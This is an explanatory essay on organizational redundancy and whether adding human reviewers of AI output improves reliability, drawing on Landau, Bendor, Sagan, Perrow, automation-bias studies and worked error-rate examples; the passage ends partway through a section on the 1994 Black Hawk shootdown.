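# Redundancy in organizations, and when extra human reviewers of AI reduce reliability

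## What it means to have several people check an AI's output

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. The output may be a reply to a patient, a change to a piece of software or a figure copied from a company report. If one reviewer seems too few, an organization can add another. Researchers who study organizations call this redundancy, which means having more people or units able to do a job than the job needs, so that a single failure does not cause the whole system to fail. The dispute over whether redundant human checkers prevent such failures is much older than the AI systems whose output they now check.

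A large health system in New York City offers an example of the practice with one reviewer. Between October 2023 and August 2024, an AI tool there drafted a reply to each message that patients sent through an online portal. A clinician who opened the message could start from the draft or write a reply from scratch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), an analysis of the audit logs of 75 professionals, reports that they used 19.4% of the drafts overall. The study covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's news release *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Reviewing a draft takes time even when nothing is wrong with it, and the tool added to the clinicians' reading by also writing drafts for messages that nobody ever answered.

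Those clinicians could rewrite a draft as they pleased. Many review processes give the person less freedom, and in the simplest the person can only approve or reject what the AI produces. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls this "trivial monitoring". Its example is a route planner that offers the driver a single route to accept or refuse, rather than offering several routes or working out the journey with the driver step by step. The paper argues, on theoretical grounds, that a person in such a passive role may be especially prone to fatigue, to over-trusting the machine and to lacking the nerve to stop it. Approve-or-reject review is still the natural place to start, because its results are easy to count.

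Organizations usually add a second reviewer after something has gone wrong, or because they fear it will. In early 2026, after a series of outages disrupted customer orders, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. Engineers had to get two reviews of a change before deploying it, according to NDTV, which drew on a Business Insider report of internal documents. AI's role in the outages is disputed. NDTV linked one of them to Amazon's AI coding assistant. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents under discussion related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. The case is decent evidence of how a large company reacts to failures, in this instance by adding a reviewer, but it is weak evidence about AI-written code.

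### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A review process can make two kinds of error. It can let a harmful or wrong output through, which is a *false approval*, or block a sound one, which is a *false rejection*. The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs that one reviewer fails to flag.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, using a theory from psychology about how people tell a signal from noise. In this theory, a reviewer has some ability to tell good outputs from bad ones and a threshold for flagging an output as bad. A reviewer who lowers the threshold catches more bad outputs but also blocks more good ones, without getting any better at telling them apart.

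*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows both errors in a setting close to the bare gate. The researchers gave 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and asked whether the value above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. They had written the values by hand to control where the mistakes were. Participants who disliked AI caught more of the wrong values and also rejected more of the right ones, but were more accurate overall.

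Miss rates depended heavily on the kind of mistake. Participants missed slips, such as two confused digits, 18% of the time. They missed about 23% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and 69% of errors they could spot only by understanding a rule about what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One table tested whether participants would wrongly reject a correct value. Seeing that the value was correct took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% of participants accepted it. A single miss rate for "the reviewer" is therefore a simplification, because it averages over easy and hard mistakes.

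### A running example

In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful and 9,800 are sound. One person reviews them all, missing 20% of the harmful outputs and wrongly rejecting 5% of the sound ones.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 40 (false approvals) | 160 | 200 |
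| Sound outputs | 9,310 | 490 (false rejections) | 9,800 |
| Total | 9,350 | 650 | 10,000 |

The reviewer stops 160 harmful outputs and lets 40 through, which reduces the harmful share from 2% of all outputs to about 0.4% of those that pass. The reviewer also blocks 490 sound outputs. These make up three quarters of all rejections because sound outputs are so much more common than harmful ones.

Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge this reviewer. Somebody who approved everything without looking would be right 98% of the time. The reviewer in the example is right in 9,470 cases out of 10,000, or 94.7%, but is far more useful if a harmful output does serious damage. The number of false rejections worth accepting to avoid one false approval depends on the consequences of each, which differ between a patient message and a marketing slogan.

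The example also assumes that a person checks every output. An organization may instead accept some outputs automatically and send only the doubtful ones to a human. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such a policy for AI audits of patient records. Most of them work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Two AI systems of nearly equal accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%) needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% reliability target. How much checking a system needs therefore depends partly on how well its doubtful outputs can be told apart from the rest.

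### Leaning on the machine's answer

Reviewers of AI outputs see the machine's answer before forming their own, and people tend to rely on that answer and discount evidence against it. Researchers call this *automation bias*. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the term comes from studies of aviation.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using short puzzles that tempt people towards a wrong intuitive answer. Some participants worked alone. Others could consult a chatbot that, unknown to them, the researchers had programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A 2025 trial with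 44 physicians in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did not include a comparison with unaided physicians. Those who received sound AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases. Bad advice was worse than good advice, even for doctors with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, but the trial does not show how they would have done with no advice.

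Other studies find weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, with the general public. Participants made their own identification first and then received an AI recommendation. The public abandoned their own view for incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the cadets at 3.9%. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may explain part of the difference from Shaw and Nave's results, though the studies measure different things and their percentages should not be compared directly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People gained 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they did no worse but did not improve significantly.

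The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether the reviewer is held accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The 20% miss rate in the running example therefore has to be measured on people who see the AI's answer when they judge it. Testing the same people without the AI's answer would give a different number.

### Order, timing and the decision rule

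When several people review an AI's output, it is easy to confuse reviewing one after another, reviewing at the same time, and the way the organization turns their verdicts into a decision.

When people review one after another, the later reviewer usually knows what the earlier one decided and may see only some of the outputs. When they review at the same time, each sees every output and, if the organization keeps them apart, judges it without knowing the other's verdict. In both cases, the organization needs a rule for disagreements. Under an *all-must-approve rule*, an output passes only if every reviewer approves it. Under a *one-approval-suffices rule*, it passes as soon as any reviewer approves it. Other rules fall between these two. For example, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of AI-drafted replies to adolescent patients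 and their families in which two pediatricians assessed the drafts and a third resolved their differences.

Either rule can go with either timing. In the running example, a second person might check only the 9,350 outputs that the first has approved, with the power to block them. This is an all-must-approve rule carried out in sequence. If the second person instead hears appeals, checking only the 650 rejected outputs and releasing those that seem sound, the review is still sequential but one approval is enough. Checking the approved outputs can only reduce the 40 false approvals, as long as the first reviewer works as before. Hearing appeals can only add to them, but it also rescues some of the 490 sound outputs that the first reviewer rejected.

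The usual terms make this hard to see. Organization theorists call it *serial review* when every reviewer must approve and *parallel review* when one approval is enough, though the names suggest a difference in timing. Engineers use the same words in another sense. Parts are in parallel when any one working part is enough, like two pumps that feed the same tank, and in series when all of them must work, like the links of a chain.

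Whether an engineer would draw a review process in parallel or in series depends on which failure is the concern. Under an all-must-approve rule, one alert reviewer is enough to stop a harmful output, so an engineer concerned about harmful releases would draw the reviewers in parallel, though an organization theorist calls the same process serial. A sound output passes only if every reviewer judges it correctly, so an engineer concerned about blocked outputs would draw them in series. Under a one-approval-suffices rule, the engineer would swap the two drawings. The rule names are clumsy, but they mean the same thing whichever failure is the concern.

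### What a second reviewer might do

Organizations that add a reviewer because they fear harmful outputs generally want the all-must-approve rule, as Amazon's two required reviews suggest. How much the rule helps depends first on whether the reviewers make *independent errors*, meaning that one reviewer's miss on an item does not make another's miss on it more likely. In the running example, if errors were independent, a second reviewer with the same 20% miss rate would miss 20% of the 40 outputs that got past the first, the same share as of all 200. If those 40 got through because they were hard to judge, or because the AI put them persuasively, the second reviewer may well miss more than 20% of them. Nanda Min Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, warns of the same weakness when one person is paired with one machine. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*,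 Htin writes that a human who defaults to the automated answer creates "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system".

The reviewers' behavior may change too. A first reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same outputs might read less carefully, letting more than 40 harmful outputs reach the colleague. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication lets an organization be more reliable than the people in it, while Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, argued in 2004 that it can backfire. In this example, where one reviewer lets 40 harmful outputs through, they would disagree about whether adding a second reviewer lets through fewer, about as many, or more.

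## The case for redundancy: Landau on reliable organizations built from fallible people

Landau would expect fewer harmful outputs to get through with the second reviewer. His 1969 article, "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap", opens with his account of a flight that had a mechanical failure soon after takeoff, headed for the nearest airport, and landed safely. Landau later learned from the pilot that something had gone wrong with the rudder and that the pilot had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. An airliner has more ways of performing its important functions than it needs on an ordinary flight, and Landau thought this, rather than luck, explained why airliners are so reliable.

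Most students of public administration held the opposite view about government, believing that if two agencies did the same job, one of them was unnecessary. The legal scholar Michael Doran writes in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) that Landau later called this a "cardinal doctrine" of the field. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk, gives the example of the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced at the Pentagon, which aimed to eliminate all duplication between weapons programs.

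Landau objected that people make mistakes, and that a fully streamlined organization has no spare capacity to absorb them. He and Donald Chisholm (1988) later made the point most bluntly in *The arrogance of optimism*, arguing that the most important fact about any organization is that it is prone to error, whether from carelessness, fear, fatigue or greed. If it keeps only the minimum of people and machines, the failure of one part can endanger the whole. One of their examples is Chrysler, which copied the Japanese practice of holding no inventory of parts. Soon afterwards, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because there were no parts in stock.

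Landau also wrote that if an organization had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*). He reasoned that a plan becomes an experiment once someone puts it into effect, and that an experiment without a control cannot show whether another course would have worked better. He therefore wanted organizations to follow several competing strategies at once and to keep them separate.

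The claim is too strong as he worded it. An organization with one unit for each job does discover some of its errors, for instance when a customer complains or a bridge falls down. But it often discovers them only through the damage they cause, and some never come to light. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) gives an example. When the US Navy wanted a small nuclear warhead for its Polaris missile, the Los Alamos laboratory said that nobody could build one. Edward Teller, of the rival Livermore laboratory, promised one within five years, and the Navy tested the missile in 1962. The story rests on Teller's own recollection. If it is right, a government with only Los Alamos to ask would have believed a wrong answer and might never have learned that it was wrong.

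The same holds in the running example. With one reviewer, the 40 harmful outputs that get through look the same as the 9,310 sound ones that the reviewer also approved. If a second person checks all 9,350 and flags some of the 40, the organization stops those outputs and learns something about how often the first reviewer misses harmful outputs.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers had already worked on this problem. In the 1950s, when computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from components that sometimes fail. He proposed using more tubes rather than better ones, with each signal carried on several lines at once and the majority of the lines deciding its value. If there are three lines and each is wrong one time in 100, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about three times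 in 10,000. The part that takes the majority can fail too, but von Neumann showed that the gain survives these failures as long as the components are good enough to begin with.

Extra parts produce this result only if they are, as Pierce (1964) put it in *Redundancy in Computers*, "so arranged that they interact to suppress errors". In the simplest arrangement, any single working part is enough. If each of *n* parts fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ.

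Jonathan Bendor, a student of Landau's, illustrated this multiplication rule with a car that has two independent brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit fails one time in 10, both fail one time in 100. A third such circuit lowers the chance of having no brakes to one in 1,000. In a 1973 article, which Doran quotes, Landau had done the same calculation for systems that each fail one time in 100. The table compares both examples with the reviewers in the running example, who each miss 20% of harmful outputs and work under an all-must-approve rule.

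| Independent safeguards | All of Bendor's brakes fail | All of Landau's systems fail | Harmful outputs that pass, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.3 |

Redundancy appeals to organizations because it can improve reliability without anyone getting better at the job. Three people who each miss a fifth of the harmful outputs would together miss fewer than one in 100. Aviation regulators rely on the same arithmetic. The US Federal Aviation Administration can demand evidence that a safety-critical element of a civil airplane fails no more than once in a billion hours of use. *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, published by STLE, a society of lubrication engineers, traces this standard to von Neumann. No manufacturer could test a part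 for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. But three independent systems, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, would in theory all fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

The table's last column counts only harmful outputs. Every added reviewer can also block sound outputs, a kind of error that the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann later added to Landau's theory.

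### The conditions Landau attached

Landau's calculation assumes that the systems are "statistically independent" and "rated equally". The equal rating only simplifies the arithmetic. If one reviewer misses 20% of harmful outputs and another misses 50%, and their errors are independent, 10% of them get past both. Independence matters far more, because without it the miss rates can't simply be multiplied.

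Bendor argued, as Doran notes, that redundant systems need not be completely independent to be worth having, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose that whenever one brake circuit fails, there is an even chance that the other fails too. Both then fail together one time in 20, compared with one in 100 if they were independent and one in 10 for a single circuit. In the running example, a second reviewer who missed half of what the first had missed would leave 20 harmful outputs, compared with 8 if the reviewers were independent and 40 with only one reviewer. The benefit reaches zero only when the second safeguard fails every time the first does. This is a strong point in Landau's favor, though it assumes that adding the second safeguard does not make the first one worse. Only evidence about human reviewers of the same AI output can show how far they fall short of independence.

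Landau argued for selective redundancy and did not claim that it always works. Landau and Chisholm recommend starting with what engineers call fault analysis, in which people from outside the project look for ways a plan could fail and work out what each failure would do to the whole. Redundancy then goes where a single failure would be disastrous. On this reasoning, a Boeing 747 has three navigation systems and three pilots, two human and one automatic. An organization that took this advice would find out which AI outputs could do serious harm and concentrate its reviewers on those, rather than put a second reviewer on every output.

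### Duplication and overlap

Landau's title names both duplication and overlap, which people often confuse. Under duplication, two units do the same job in the same way, like two identical engines. Under overlap, units have different jobs, but each can do part of another's. The pilot in his anecdote relied on overlap when he had no spare rudder and steered with parts of the aircraft that were there for other purposes. Such a substitute usually does the job less well than an exact copy, but whatever broke the original is less likely to have broken the substitute too. Landau thought that overlap lets a system keep working after severe local damage, as its remaining parts adjust to one another.

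Allan Lerner's 1986 article "There Is More than One Way to Be Redundant" kept Landau's two types of redundancy and distinguished three methods of putting them into practice. Blanken and Lepore, writing about armed forces, instead sort redundancy by whether the units are identical and whether the organization needs only the best result or can use all the results.

| | Only the best result counts | Every result counts |
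|---|---|---|
| Identical units | True redundancy: several channels carrying one military message | Expanded capacity: more armored divisions of the same kind |
| Different units | Mission overlap: bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, any of which could retaliate alone | Portfolio diversification: fighter planes and anti-aircraft guns defending the same cities |

The distinction is useful for human review because organizations can easily mistake expanded capacity for redundancy. Ten reviewers who each read a tenth of an AI system's outputs finish faster, but each output still has only one reviewer, so nobody else can catch what that person misses. Two similar reviewers who both read everything provide true redundancy. A physician and a pharmacist who both read every AI-drafted reply to a patient are closer to mission overlap, since each is likely to notice some mistakes the other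 would miss.

### Buses, trains and an earthquake

Bendor tested Landau's theory on public transport. His book *Parallel Systems* (1985) grew out of research that included case studies of three American cities or regions. *Redundancy in Public Transit* summarizes that research.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, one agency ran buses and another ran the BART rail system, and their routes overlapped. Both were unreliable. The bus agency had two long strikes, and BART had mechanical trouble and labor disputes of its own. But the agencies were almost completely independent, so trouble at one did not spread to the other. Together they were more reliable than either alone, which illustrates Landau's claim that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts.

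Washington, D.C. fitted the theory less well. A single agency ran both buses and trains there, and it did better than Bendor had hypothesized, largely because the engineers had chosen a conservative technical design. Redundancy is evidently not the only way to become reliable. The monopoly did have drawbacks, since managers absorbed in finishing the rail system neglected the old buses and their riders. Merging the agencies did not clearly save money in itself, although cutting the bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

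In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two agencies drew up rival plans for a new transit system. The rivalry gave the state legislature time and material to consider the problem, and none of the participants had imagined the final design at the start. The rivalry also turned planning into a personal quarrel. This case illustrates Landau's point about detecting errors more than his point about backups, because each agency had a reason to look for faults in the other's plan.

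Three cases cannot establish a general law, and the cities differed in many ways besides redundancy. But in 1989 the Loma Prieta earthquake tested the Bay Area more severely than any strike. It damaged the Bay Bridge and several elevated freeways, yet most commuters were soon getting to work without great hardship. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* credits mainly the parallel routes, especially other bridges and BART's tunnel under the bay, which had ample unused capacity. Santa Cruz had only one major road over the mountains, and the earthquake cut the city off almost completely. The article is an advocate's account, and it acknowledges that Santa Cruz was closer to the epicenter and that no planner had built the parallel routes as insurance.

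If BART's trains had already been full before the earthquake, the tunnel would have been little help to drivers who could no longer cross the bridge. Similarly, when a colleague starts missing things, a second reviewer with a full workload may have no time to check their work, even though the organization chart shows two checks.

### Aircraft carriers and control rooms

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called *high reliability organizations*, which did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Much of the redundancy they observed consisted of people watching one another's work.

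*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Nearly everyone involved in landing a plane takes part in constant talk and confirmation over several channels at once. Experienced crew members react at once to anything that does not fit, though they do not follow every word. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt operations on seeing a danger. In air traffic control, the researchers saw colleagues gather round a controller whose traffic had become heavy to help watch the screen.

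People, unlike brake circuits, might stop checking when they know that others are checking too. These observations answer that doubt about Landau's theory, because people on carriers and in control rooms kept checking over long periods and under pressure. But the studies do not prove that redundancy made these organizations safe. The researchers chose them for their good safety records, and had no matching group of carriers with fewer cross-checks and more accidents for comparison. The crews also trained relentlessly under leaders who put safety first, which might explain the good records instead. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that extra safeguards can help cause accidents in complex systems.

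Landau and Chisholm come closer to a comparison, between two periods at NASA. In the 1960s, while preparing to land people on the moon, NASA developed alternative designs in parallel and backed up critical components, and a unit outside the normal chain of command reviewed every launch decision. For the space shuttle, NASA cut back testing and, to save money, removed redundancies, and in 1986 it lost *Challenger* and its crew.

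The comparison is weaker than they make it sound. The period they admire includes the 1967 fire that killed three astronauts on the ground. A lack of checkers also doesn't explain the loss of *Challenger*, because engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned about the rubber seals on the booster rockets the evening before the launch and asked for a delay. Their warning never reached the official who made the final decision. Unlike a junior sailor on a carrier deck, the engineers who saw the danger had no power to stop a launch.

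### When redundancy is worth its cost

Critics say that even if all this is true, redundancy costs too much, because the money spent on a second unit could have bought something new. As US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld said that someone doing a redundant task "is not contributing to our defense".

Landau and Chisholm reply that critics of redundancy count its cost but overlook the cost of failure. They cite an estimate that the *Challenger* disaster cost $3.2 billion, and doubt that the checks which might have prevented it would have cost more. This reasoning relies on hindsight, because an organization deciding whether to add checks has to weigh their cost against the *chance* of a failure. Landau and Chisholm accept that in theory there is a best amount to spend on reliability, but they don't say how to find it.

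Blanken and Lepore supply one for a simple case. Suppose that success at a task is worth *V*, that each unit costs *C*, and that each succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the other. One unit then has an expected payoff of *sV* − *C*. With two units, the chance that at least one succeeds is *s*(2 − *s*), so the expected payoff is *s*(2 − *s*)*V* − 2*C*. Subtracting one from the other shows that the second unit is worth having if

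(1 − *s*) × *s* × *V* > *C*.

The second unit helps only when the first fails and the second succeeds, so it is worth adding only if the value of those occasions exceeds its cost. The product (1 − *s*) × *s* is largest when *s* is one half, so this kind of redundancy adds most when the units are mediocre. A backup is rarely needed if the units nearly always succeed, and it will probably fail as well if they nearly always fail.

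The reviewers in the running example catch 80% of harmful outputs, so *s* is 0.8 and the product is 0.16. Of 200 harmful outputs, a second reviewer with independent errors stops 32 that the first let through. Suppose each check costs $2. Checking the 9,350 outputs that the first reviewer approved then costs $18,700, so the second reviewer is worth having if a harmful output does more than about $584 of damage. A third reviewer would check about 8,850 outputs to stop about six more harmful ones, and would be worth having only if each did more than roughly $2,770 of damage. Both damage thresholds are too low because they leave out the sound outputs that each extra reviewer wrongly blocks.

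Blanken and Lepore also consider a second unit that succeeds whenever the first fails. It is worth having if (1 − *s*) × *V* > *C*, which is easier to satisfy. Two units can complement each other this way only if each succeeds at least half the time, a limit Blanken and Lepore do not mention. They describe how aircraft and tanks can approach this pattern over a campaign against enemy tanks. The tanks keep fighting when winter weather grounds the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly again when the spring thaw leaves the tanks stuck in mud. In the running example, a second reviewer who perfectly complemented the first would stop all 40 harmful outputs that the first missed, a modest gain over the 32 that an independent reviewer would stop. A second reviewer who missed exactly the same outputs as the first would stop none of them, at the same cost of $18,700.

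Redundancy is often easier to justify for a limited time. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes research managers who keep two or more approaches going until they can see which is best, because it is hard to pick the winner early. Doran favors a similar division in lawmaking, with more redundancy when Congress designs programs and less when agencies carry them out. In the 1950s, the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general thought were about as alike as a Ford and a Chevrolet. Blanken and Lepore count this as waste driven by services that wanted to expand. A defender of Landau could answer that nobody knew in advance which missile would work, though that defense weakens once one of them does. In reviewing AI output, there is no comparable point at which the uncertainty ends. The cost of reviewers recurs with every batch,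 and an organization has to repeat the calculation whenever the share of harmful outputs or the reviewers' miss rates change.

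## The case against redundancy: Sagan and Perrow on how it backfires

So far, the worst a second reviewer could do was stop nothing and waste $18,700. Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan argued that an extra safeguard can also cause a failure itself or weaken the safeguards already in place. If this is true of reviewers, two people could let through more than the 40 harmful outputs that one person misses.

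Perrow developed his view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a small local fault grew into a crisis because the operators misunderstood what was happening in the plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he identified two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has *tight coupling* if trouble spreads from part to part faster than anyone can understand it and step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff usually have time to sort out a problem with enrollment. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow concluded that such a system will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it.

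If Perrow is right, a backup protects against the failure of a part but adds to the danger from interactions between parts, because it is one more part with its own connections to everything else. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how regulators judge complex technology, reports Perrow's opinion that the space shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not predict its behavior. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Nichols and Wildavsky similarly criticized regulators for adding safety devices to nuclear plants wherever they could, because each new device interacts with the rest of the plant and some of those interactions create new threats.

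### The Fermi reactor

Unit 1 of the Enrico Fermi plant, near Detroit, used liquid sodium to cool its core. When the design was nearly complete, someone pointed out that if the core melted, the molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. To spread the fuel out, the designers added six cone-shaped metal guides, each with a thin liner of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

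Two of the liners came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the underside of the core, where they blocked the flow of coolant to some of the fuel. On October 5, 1966, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Two fuel elements had partly melted. The guides, which were meant to limit the damage from a meltdown, had caused a partial one. Workers found that the guides served no useful safety function and removed them before the reactor restarted.

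The accident is good evidence that a safety device can cause the failure it is meant to contain. It is weaker evidence against redundancy, because the guides did not duplicate any other part. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, also thinks that people could have prevented it. During the design review, nobody seems to have asked what would happen if a liner broke loose, the kind of question Landau and Chisholm wanted fault analysis to raise. The plant's instruments also gave a warning. In June, the coolant leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than the coolant leaving its neighbors, and in August it was 40 to 47% hotter. The workers suspected the thermometers, moved four fuel elements to test that idea, and restarted the reactor.

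### Complexity in a review process

Backups also need a system to manage them. When an aircraft engine fails, a sensor has to detect the failure, and a computer or a pilot has to shut down the right engine and correct for the lost thrust. Downer points out that this system becomes as critical as the engines. Making it redundant would require another system to manage its backups, and so on indefinitely. In 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed near Kegworth in England after one engine began to fail and the pilot shut down the other one.

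A review process with several people also needs to be managed. Suppose one reviewer approves an AI-drafted reply to a patient and a colleague then corrects the dose it mentions. If the corrected reply goes straight out, only one person has checked the version the patient receives, although the record shows two reviews. If it goes back to the first reviewer, the patient waits longer. If the two disagree about the dose, someone needs the authority to decide, and nobody is left to check whether that decision is right.

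These problems are real, but Perrow's theory applies much more to some kinds of AI output than to others. A reply to a patient can usually wait an hour while two reviewers sort out any confusion, and a mistake in one reply does not affect the next. A change to software on which hundreds of other programs depend is closer to what Perrow had in mind. An added reviewer who can edit outputs can also make a sound one harmful. A reviewer who can only approve or reject cannot do that, but may still do harm by delaying a sound output.

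### Sagan and the nuclear guards

Sagan had already applied Perrow's ideas to nuclear weapons in a 1993 book. According to Downer, Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network had brought the country close to nuclear war. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, he turned his attention to the people who guard nuclear sites.

Experts were urging Congress to add guards at power plants, weapons facilities and storage sites. The abstract of Sagan's 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, explains why this appeals to leaders. After a disaster they need to show that they are doing something, and adding people is the simplest response even when the causes are uncertain. Amazon followed the same pattern when it required two reviews of each software change after its outages. Sagan warned that the extra guards could make the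 sites less secure through common-mode failure, shirking or overcompensation.

Sagan's most important objection to Landau is that redundancy may work differently with people than with machines. Engineers developed the theory for parts that are "unaware of each other's existence", as he put it in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. Guards and reviewers know they have colleagues and may change what they do as a result.

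### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Sagan objected that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, shows the difference. The guidance computer produced a number too big for it to handle and shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke up with four satellites on board.

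A backup like Ariane's doesn't protect against a fault it shares with the primary system. Sagan used aircraft engines to show that redundancy can also make things worse. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also catch fire or explode. He assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and that any one working engine can keep the plane flying.

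| Engines | An engine failure destroys the aircraft | Every engine stops, without destroying it | Total risk of losing the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 0.02% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 0.001% | 15.1% |

Two engines are safer than one, but three are more dangerous than either. A plane with two engines is already unlikely to lose all its power, so a third adds little protection but as much risk of fire as each of the others.

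The example does not depend much on the 10%. If each engine fails with probability *p*, and a share *c* of failures destroys the aircraft, the risk is *p* with one engine and 2*cp* + (1 − 2*c*)*p*² with two. The second engine therefore reduces the risk by

(1 − 2*c*) × *p* × (1 − *p*).

This is positive whenever *c* is below one half, so a second engine helps if fewer than half of failures destroy the aircraft, however reliable the engines are. Sagan's 40% is far higher than anyone would accept in an airliner, but the argument also works with a lower figure. Downer assumes that one failure in ten destroys the plane and, as before, that each engine fails one time in ten. The risk is then 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Perrow himself had written that two engines are better than one and four better than two, but Boeing chose two for the 777, partly because of a calculation like Sagan's,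 though with very different probabilities.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He used service experience with jet engines to distinguish between failures that spread from one part to another and failures in which an outside cause hits several parts at once. An exploding engine, for example, can damage other parts. In 1982, an outside cause, volcanic ash, stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. The crew restarted them after the plane descended below the ash.

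Yellman's distinction matters a great deal for Sagan's argument because an added engine is dangerous only if its failure can spread. Against ash, four engines are no better than one, but no worse. Most common-mode failures among reviewers are more like ash. If an AI's answer is so persuasive that everyone who reads it believes it, a second reviewer doesn't help with that answer but does no harm. When every reviewer must approve an output, one reviewer's miss can cause a colleague to miss a harmful output only if it changes how the colleague checks, for instance when the first reviewer attaches a confident note saying that the figures are correct. Sagan's counterpart to the exploding engine in the case of guards was an insider who helps the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a single traitor matters less in a larger force.

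Common causes of failure can be hard to find because they often lie outside the safeguards. All three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 failed on one flight after the same maintenance staff had left the sealing rings off each engine's oil lines. Airlines that fly twin-engine planes across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on different engines. Two reviewers who learned the job from the same trainer and use the same checklist may likewise make the same mistake.

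Deciding by majority doesn't solve this. Communications of the ACM describes a case in which two faulty programs had similar bugs and kept outvoting the correct one. Designing the safeguards differently helps more. In experiments that Downer reviews, backups of different designs were safer than identical ones, though less safe than truly independent ones would have been. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) similarly say in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that redundant parts are rarely independent, but that adding one generally makes a system less likely to fail. That is close to Bendor's position and probably the right starting assumption for reviewers, but it concerns parts that don't react to one another.

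### Shirking and the Black Hawk shootdown

Shirking means checking less carefully because others are also expected to check. In Sagan's example, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. Carroll (2004) retells it in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, a commentary on Sagan's article. The second F-15 pilot was there to confirm independently what the helicopters were, but he could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

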